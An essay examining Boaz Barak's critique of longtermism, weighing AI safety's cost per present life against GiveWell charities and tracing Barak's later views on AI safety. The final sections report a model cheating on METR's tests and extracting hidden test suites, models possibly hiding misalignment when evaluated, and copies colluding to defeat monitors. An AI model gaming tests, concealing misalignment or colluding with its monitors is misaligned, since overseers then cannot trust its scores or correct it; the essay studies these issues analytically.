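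Four years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, showed how that reasoning could go. He counted only people who already exist and compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone alive today will die without a great medical advance, which superintelligence might provide. Someone with 40 years left to live would live longer on average by taking a 3% chance of another 1,400 years and a 97% chance of immediate death. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, which allow for safety progress and the diminishing value of extra years, it is still often worth accepting a high chance of catastrophe. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly to advanced AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

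Bostrom wrote in a discussion of the paper that he doesn't endorse this stance all things considered. He was examining one part of a more complicated morality. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences, nevertheless read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Barak doesn't have to accept Bostrom's result, because he insists that we "first do no harm" to living people. But caring only about living people doesn't by itself make someone cautious about AI.

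### The cost of saving people now alive

For people who don't count future lives, whether AI safety is a good cause depends partly on how much it costs to save a life today. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the spending would save 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), the malaria, vitamin A and vaccination programmes it recommends save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. On these figures, saving a life through AI safety costs two to four times as much.

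The 0.001 points come from a deliberately low estimate of the risk, 0.1% over the century. The next table keeps the assumption that $1 billion averts one catastrophe in 100 and changes only the risk:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Living people saved per $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |

AI safety overtakes GiveWell's charities when the risk reaches roughly 0.3%. Another commenter on Alexander's essay had also said, without calculations, that the case depends on the size of the risk. In that commenter's view, a longtermist would still treat AI as one of the most important problems at a risk of one in 1,000 over the next 30 years, but the "short-termist" case needs a risk of 1% or more, and the arguments for numbers that high are "brittle".

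When only present lives count, a tenfold error can reverse the answer, and Barak thinks forecasts can be no more accurate than that. His doubts about forecasting therefore have more force here than against Greaves and MacAskill's original comparison, where even the restricted estimate of the future could be off by a factor of 4,000 without changing the answer.

Alexander was more confident. He reckoned that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $30 million. He thought the same money could probably achieve much more than a one-in-a-million chance if spent on existential risk. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, it would achieve less than a third of that chance. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) challenged him on this point. Lifland put the cost of saving a present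 life at $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through preventing pandemics and $4,500 through GiveWell's charities. He thought these estimates were too rough to show that existential risk clearly came first. He got the pandemic figure by dividing $104,167 by about 100, because the source had called its estimate conservative.

Commenters gave reasons why even Lifland's figures might be too favourable to work on existential risk. One noted that by the time of a catastrophe late in the century, many people alive today would already be dead and the rest would be old. GiveWell's programmes, by contrast, mostly save small children, who have most of their lives ahead of them. Another expected later donations to be 10 to 100 times less effective than the first billion dollars. Animal charities might also do better than either existential risk work or GiveWell's programmes, depending on how much a chicken's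 suffering counts.

GiveWell's numbers rest on better evidence, but they are also estimates. GiveWell (2017) doesn't take them literally, because they depend on limited data and on value judgements, such as how to compare raising someone's income with averting a death. In 2011 it found that a published figure from another source was wrong by a factor of about 100.

### What governments should pay

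Governments already pay far more than $5,500 to save a life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley use this to argue for spending on catastrophic risk even if future generations don't matter at all. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, which is more than half of a world population under nine billion. An American alive today therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

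They then propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life saved is $7 million, so the benefit comes to $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

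The package passes the government's test at about $2.2 million per American life saved. When lives worldwide are counted, it costs about $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if we assume the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic. Both figures are well above GiveWell's. A government can therefore have good reason to fund the whole package, while a donor who wants to save as many present lives as possible would save more by funding bednets. Lifland had made the same objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument, saying that altruists should compare a project with the best use of their money anywhere, not with what the US government will pay.

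The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement that Barak could reject. If the true reduction were a tenth as large, the benefits would fall to about $65 billion and the package as a whole would cost more than it's worth. But the case for its pandemic measures doesn't depend on forecasts of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. The world has had about one pandemic that bad per century, and a historical rate is the kind of evidence Barak asks for.

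A 7% annual discount matters little for a project that delivers its benefits within ten years, since it cuts them by about half at most. Over longer periods, even a small rate has strange results if it measures how much people matter. A commenter in Alexander's thread pointed out that at 1% a year, someone in ancient Egypt should have preferred that all seven billion people alive today be tortured rather than Tutankhamun.

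Shulman and Thornley also answer the blog commenter who asked why longtermism should involve sacrificing anyone. They argue that if the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It could pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilization, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to support ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, because it would lower existential risk by almost as much as a strictly longtermist policy. The main exception is refuges, which do little for people alive today.

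### When nearly everyone dies

Refuges are worth building if the survival of a few people matters far out of proportion to their number. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered whether it does at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit*, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

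With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If only present lives count, the additional loss from the second war is about 1% as bad as the loss from the first. But if the survivors of the first war would have rebuilt, and a quadrillion people would have followed them, the additional loss is more than 100,000 times worse.

Barak thinks it makes no difference how much worse extinction would be than losing half of humanity, because both are bad enough to prevent. That is true when the same action prevents both, but not when money for one has to come out of the other. Suppose one programme cuts the chance of a plague that kills half of humanity by one percentage point, and another, at the same price, cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth of a point. The second is better only if extinction is more than ten times as bad as the plague.

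Real choices can depend on this ratio. In a Twitter exchange that Lifland quoted, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for putting AI first because it would kill everyone, whereas even a terrible engineered pandemic would probably leave enough survivors for civilization to recover. The ratio can also affect when to switch on an AI. A commenter on Alexander's essay imagined one that would almost certainly be wonderful but had one chance in a trillion of killing everyone, a risk that would fall a thousandfold if people waited a century. A longtermist would wait, but someone who cares only about people alive today would switch it on now.

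Alexander made a partial concession in his reply to Lifland. He wrote that his longtermism, "such as it is", came down to a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. The choice between the two programmes depends on how much worse extinction is. On Manheim's version of longtermism, where the whole future counts for about as much as the present, extinction is four times as bad as losing half of humanity, and the plague programme is still the better choice. If a quadrillion future people count in full, extinction is about 250,000 times as bad, and the extinction programme is better by a wide margin.

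## Whether long-term risks can be reduced without measurable short-term progress

The two imaginary programmes against plague and extinction had known effects. One cut a risk by a percentage point and the other by a tenth of a point. Barak's third argument is that people running such a programme could not know its effect, or even whether it was helping, because probabilities are invisible until the event happens. He builds on this in his fourth argument, which is that the only realistic way to avert a distant catastrophe is through a series of short-term gains that people can see and use to guide their work.

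### Why work on a risk needs a proxy

Suppose nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a treaty halves that chance. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next 50 years is then 78% with the treaty and 61% without it. Avoiding war is the more likely outcome either way, so 50 years without a nuclear war would be only weak evidence that the treaty had worked.

Regulators can measure progress in aviation safety because there are so many flights. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak puts the current rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. If a new safety rule halved that rate, the next 160 million flights would have about five fatal accidents instead of ten. A reduction in the risk of human extinction can't be measured this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to record it.

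Barak proposes working on a proxy for each long-term risk, such as carbon emissions for climate change or the number of warheads for nuclear war. He doesn't think people can do anything directly about a risk until they have found a proxy for it.

An imperfect proxy can still be useful, and Barak gives two examples from his own field. Theoretical computer scientists often judge an algorithm by its worst-case complexity, meaning how fast its running time grows with input size on the hardest inputs. An algorithm that is slow on a few contrived inputs and fast on all the others counts as slow, but the measure has still led to a great deal of progress. In machine learning, researchers compete on artificial benchmarks and train models to minimise a "loss function", a score for how wrong the output is. The training can be useful even if the score doesn't match the real task exactly.

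Barak calls the number of warheads a "pretty good proxy" for nuclear risk, though he grants that the risk may not depend directly on it. Two countries could halve their arsenals and put the remaining missiles on higher alert, which might make an accidental war more likely. But a large reduction would at least limit the damage, and inspectors can check it.

A commenter on Barak's blog thought this argument very weak, because people improve their marriages and their employees' happiness without measuring either. These examples refute Barak's heading, "We cannot improve what we cannot measure", if he means it literally. They weaken his argument less, because a couple can usually tell within weeks whether they are getting on better, even without numbers, while someone trying to prevent extinction has neither numbers nor feedback.

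### Neanderthals and nuclear war

Barak illustrates his fourth argument with two extinctions, one real and one imagined. He says most researchers believe that modern humans out-competed the Neanderthals with better tools and better ways of organising society. These advances would also have improved the Neanderthals' daily lives, so although the Neanderthals may have been incapable of making them, they were not working on the wrong problems.

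Barak imagines that humanity dies in a nuclear war 50 years from now, after treaties and sanctions have failed. He writes that, with hindsight, it might have been best to extend the Middle Ages forever by restricting education and burning scientists at the stake, or to erase all science since the seventeenth century. He can't rule out that this would have produced more total good, but he is sure it could never happen, because humanity "can not and will not halt its progress". The remaining options are diplomacy and monitoring, which reduce the arsenal one warhead at a time, and he admits that these may also fail.

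The Neanderthal example suits Barak's argument because short-term and long-term interests happened to coincide, which they don't always do. Coal and oil measurably improved people's lives, and each improvement added to the climate change that Barak now lists among society's neglected risks. The weakness of his nuclear example is that there are many options between burning scientists and removing warheads one by one, such as banning one dangerous technology and leaving the rest of science alone.

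A commenter on Barak's LessWrong repost also objected that if the Neanderthals had built a well-aligned agent far more powerful than themselves, they would still be here, and modern humans almost certainly would not. This reply is incomplete, because such an agent would also have improved the Neanderthals' lives at once, and they would have needed many smaller inventions to build it. But it does identify Barak's assumption that people can correct their mistakes after each step of progress. If one invention determines who controls the future, people may learn little about it from the steps before it.

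### What a longtermist can accept

Neither argument is about how much future people matter. A longtermist could work on disarmament for the sake of people in the year 3000 and judge her success by the same warhead count as a colleague who only wants to protect his own children. He can't observe the probability of war any better than she can.

Some longtermists on LessWrong said the same. One, who thought the size of the future should still motivate us, agreed that focusing on short-term sub-goals was practical and added that reducing poverty probably improves the far future too. Barak observes that many longtermists spend most of their time on dangers they expect within a couple of decades. Scott Alexander considered those dangers reason enough to act.

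Still, accepting Barak's method would limit what a longtermist can do. Suppose she can fund either weapons inspectors or research into how a galaxy-wide civilisation should govern itself. She can count the inspectors' results, but nobody will see the results of the research for thousands of years. Even if she calculated that the research had the higher expected value, Barak's advice would rule it out unless she could find some intermediate result to check.

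Barak also argues that his method is useful even if the long-term risk turns out to be unreal or unrelated to the short-term problem, because the researcher has still solved something. This is a good reason for a mathematician to choose a problem with a checkable answer. It is less reassuring to anyone who thinks the risk is real, because solving an unrelated problem does not reduce that risk.

### Cluelessness and hidden failure

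People may not know how much an action helps in the long run, or even whether its long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Philosophers call the second problem cluelessness. Barak comes close to it when he says that the far future probably depends chaotically on our choices.

Cluelessness about long-term effects doesn't by itself favour bednets over AI safety. A child saved from malaria may have descendants for thousands of years, and nobody knows what they will do. If all those effects count in full, a donor is as clueless about bednets as about anything else. Barak avoids this problem by giving distant people less weight, so that the child's life outweighs the unknown effects. His practical argument therefore depends on his moral one here.

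In 2026, some people in effective altruism raised a similar worry about their own work, using the term "hidden failure" for AI safety projects that achieve nothing, or do harm, without anyone noticing. A project may address the wrong problem, choose a solution that wouldn't work even if done well, or carry out a good solution badly. A company with a bad product eventually runs out of customers, but a safety project can have users, citations and funding and still have no effect on the risk, because these show only that people have adopted it.

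Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI risk for many years, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the chance that one's work does more good than harm may be only slightly above half. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause, but he advised people who want a smaller but reliably positive impact to consider farm animal welfare or global poverty, which is close to Barak's advice.

A longtermist can reply that odds slightly better than even are good enough when the stakes are huge, but nobody can estimate such odds to within two percentage points, and an error that small can turn an expected benefit into an expected harm. If a project has a 51% chance of saving a million lives and a 49% chance of causing a million deaths, it saves 20,000 lives in expectation. If its true chance of success is 49%, it causes 20,000 deaths in expectation. In most of the calculations that Barak attacked for false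 precision, even a tenfold error changes only the size of the benefit.

### When measurable progress backfires

The recent history of AI shows that pursuing verifiable short-term gains, as Barak recommends, is not a complete answer to doubt about one's long-run effects, although such doubt might lead some people to follow him.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) helped speed up AI development. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. By Barak's standards, this was an ideal project because it was useful straight away and its progress was easy to measure. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a conventionally fine-tuned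 model more than 100 times its size.

The same technique helped make ChatGPT easy to use, and ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into AI development. The essay's author doesn't claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, has argued that it mattered little to ChatGPT's effect, but the essay's author disagrees. Either way, the measured improvement in the models' answers didn't show whether the work had made the future safer.

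*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* describes another way good research could backfire. If researchers show that AI needs more safeguards but no government requires them, only cautious companies will adopt them, and reckless ones will pull ahead. This hypothesis assumes that safeguards slow companies down more than they help them sell reliable products. Benchmarks for the safeguards could not reveal this problem.

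### Barak's work on AI since 2022

In 2022, Barak treated AI as one of several powerful technologies that deserved careful thought. By January 2025, he expected AI to reach "AGI level" in its technical abilities within two to four years, though he thought its economic and social effects would take much longer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. This forecast put the main danger within the ten-year period he had exempted from his critique of longtermism.

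Barak's approach to AI safety resembles the one he recommended in 2022. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argues that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so researchers can develop and test safety methods now. He doubts that methods which show no sign of working on today's models will succeed later. He also rejects the idea that an "AI scientist" could solve the problem with one brilliant insight, because safety needs many layers of defence and takes time to put into practice. For example, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a widely used cryptographic function, had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

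This is also Barak's answer to the commenter who raised the example of a powerful Neanderthal agent, although he doesn't mention the exchange. He expects AI to improve unevenly, without a single "AGI moment", and thinks people will recognise the change in retrospect, as they do with recessions. He thinks humanity could survive even a misaligned superintelligence, provided that aligned systems have more resources. If he is right, people will have chances to correct their mistakes, but they may not if one system can gain a decisive lead.

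Barak wants to measure how reliably a model complies with a written specification, and he hopes to raise that reliability from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. But he concedes that AI has no single outcome to track comparable to safe landings in aviation, because it can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. The choice of measure therefore depends on which danger people fear. A LessWrong reader broadly agreed with the claims in Barak's *Six thoughts on AI safety*, but objected that its discussion of detection dealt with harmful requests from users, which the reader considered a tiny fraction of the risk.

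Barak has since softened his attitude to small probabilities. In *You will be OK*, posted on 1 January 2026, he writes that planners should worry about potential catastrophes "even if their probability is small", while individuals should mostly focus on the outcomes they can influence. He describes lowering the probability of doom as partly his own job. He does this through proxies, as he advised in 2022, when he wrote that nobody can see a probability rise or fall.

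He published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) in March. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions rather than data, which is a little ironic for someone who asks for measurement. He thinks that:

- AI's capabilities are still growing exponentially;
- more capable models are also better aligned, but alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes;
- models show no very significant scheming or collusion, so people can use one model to monitor another;
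- society isn't ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready.

He calls the last of these the best argument for pausing AI development. He still opposes a pause because he considers it infeasible and doubts that governments would use the time well. In 2022 he had also dismissed any halt to science as infeasible.

In a LessWrong comment, probably from spring 2026, Barak advised safety researchers to choose jobs where they make a measurable positive impact within "O(1)years" (computer scientists' shorthand for a small, fixed number of years), because he considers the future beyond that extremely uncertain. In 2023, he thought almost nobody could foresee the effects of their actions more than a couple of decades ahead, but faster AI progress has shortened the period over which he trusts a plan.

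In the same comment, Barak warned against any argument for making things worse now to make them better later. He said people who try this usually succeed only in making things worse. He was responding to the suggestion that less safe models might be better for the world because an early accident would serve as a warning, and he pointed out that nobody can control how harmful the next accident will be. He acknowledged his bias as an OpenAI employee but said he had held this view for a very long time. It is consistent with the "first do no harm" of his 2022 essay.

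The rule also counts against some arguments for building AI quickly. According to *What just happened?*, people concerned about safety defended faster progress by arguing that it would use up the easy improvements and so prevent a more sudden jump later. The author calls this kind of reasoning "extremely slippery". By Barak's rule, anyone who believed faster progress was dangerous, including people at his own company, should have distrusted the argument.

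### Whether AI's proxies can be trusted

Alignment scores are a harder case for Barak's argument than any of the examples he gave in 2022. Governments may hide warheads, but the warheads themselves don't respond to being counted, whereas an AI model can behave differently because someone is testing it, and training can reward it for doing so.

LessWrong readers mainly objected that the four graphs show people detecting less misalignment, which could mean that models are better aligned or that they hide it better. One reader imagined someone in the seventeenth century putting an iron shaving on a balance, seeing it read zero, and concluding that iron atoms have almost no weight. Others noted that companies retrain their models until the visible problems disappear, so a model will come to look aligned whether or not it is. They also argued that the absence of scheming so far is not a trend,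 because the theories that predict scheming predict it mainly in more capable models.

Barak accepted that the measurements had error bars but thought the gap between observed and actual alignment was limited, partly because people also see how models behave in everyday use. Another participant asked why critics treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment if they don't treat good behaviour as evidence against it. The reply was that a flu test can show that a patient has the flu, but a negative result doesn't show that the patient is healthy. That is true, but many negative results on different tests should make it more likely that the patient is healthy.

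Barak's case for monitoring depends on models not colluding. In another 2026 comment, he wrote that a professor would be foolish to let a student supervise his twin brother's exam, yet AI companies routinely have one copy of a model monitor another. He argues that this works because current models basically do the task in their prompt, whether that is acting or reporting on the copy that acts. Developers can then reduce missed violations by adding monitors. If each monitor misses a violation 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, three will all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Adding monitors would not help if all the copies shared a hidden goal. Copies of one model may also share blind spots without colluding, which is one reason to vary their prompts, as Barak suggests.

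Some models already exploit the tests meant to measure them. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it found the highest rate of cheating it had ever measured, and the model extracted hidden test suites. The evaluators spent more time checking for cheating than on anything else.

Barak doesn't claim that misalignment never occurs, and he agrees with METR that detecting incidents of misbehaviour is a good sign about OpenAI's safety practices. This is fair, since a test that catches cheating is working. But the amount of undetected cheating remains unknown, and a high score means little until someone has checked how the model achieved it.

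Training adds to the difficulty because it rewards a high score whether or not the model earned it by helping people. Barak remarks that a loss function needn't match the task perfectly, but exploiting the mismatch may become the easiest way to score well once a model is strong enough to do it.

Barak lists dishonesty and "reward hacking", the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system, among the challenges that nobody has fully solved, and his autumn course at Harvard included a lecture on grading and reward hacking (Barak 2026). He says his approach would fail if models became schemers. It would then be hard even to measure their alignment, he writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, because models already understand a good deal about the situations they are in. Researchers would need to examine more than the models' behaviour. He doubts that interpretability, the study of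 a model's internal workings, will become reliable enough to monitor or steer models, but he thinks researchers could use it to tell whether one training method produces more deception than another.
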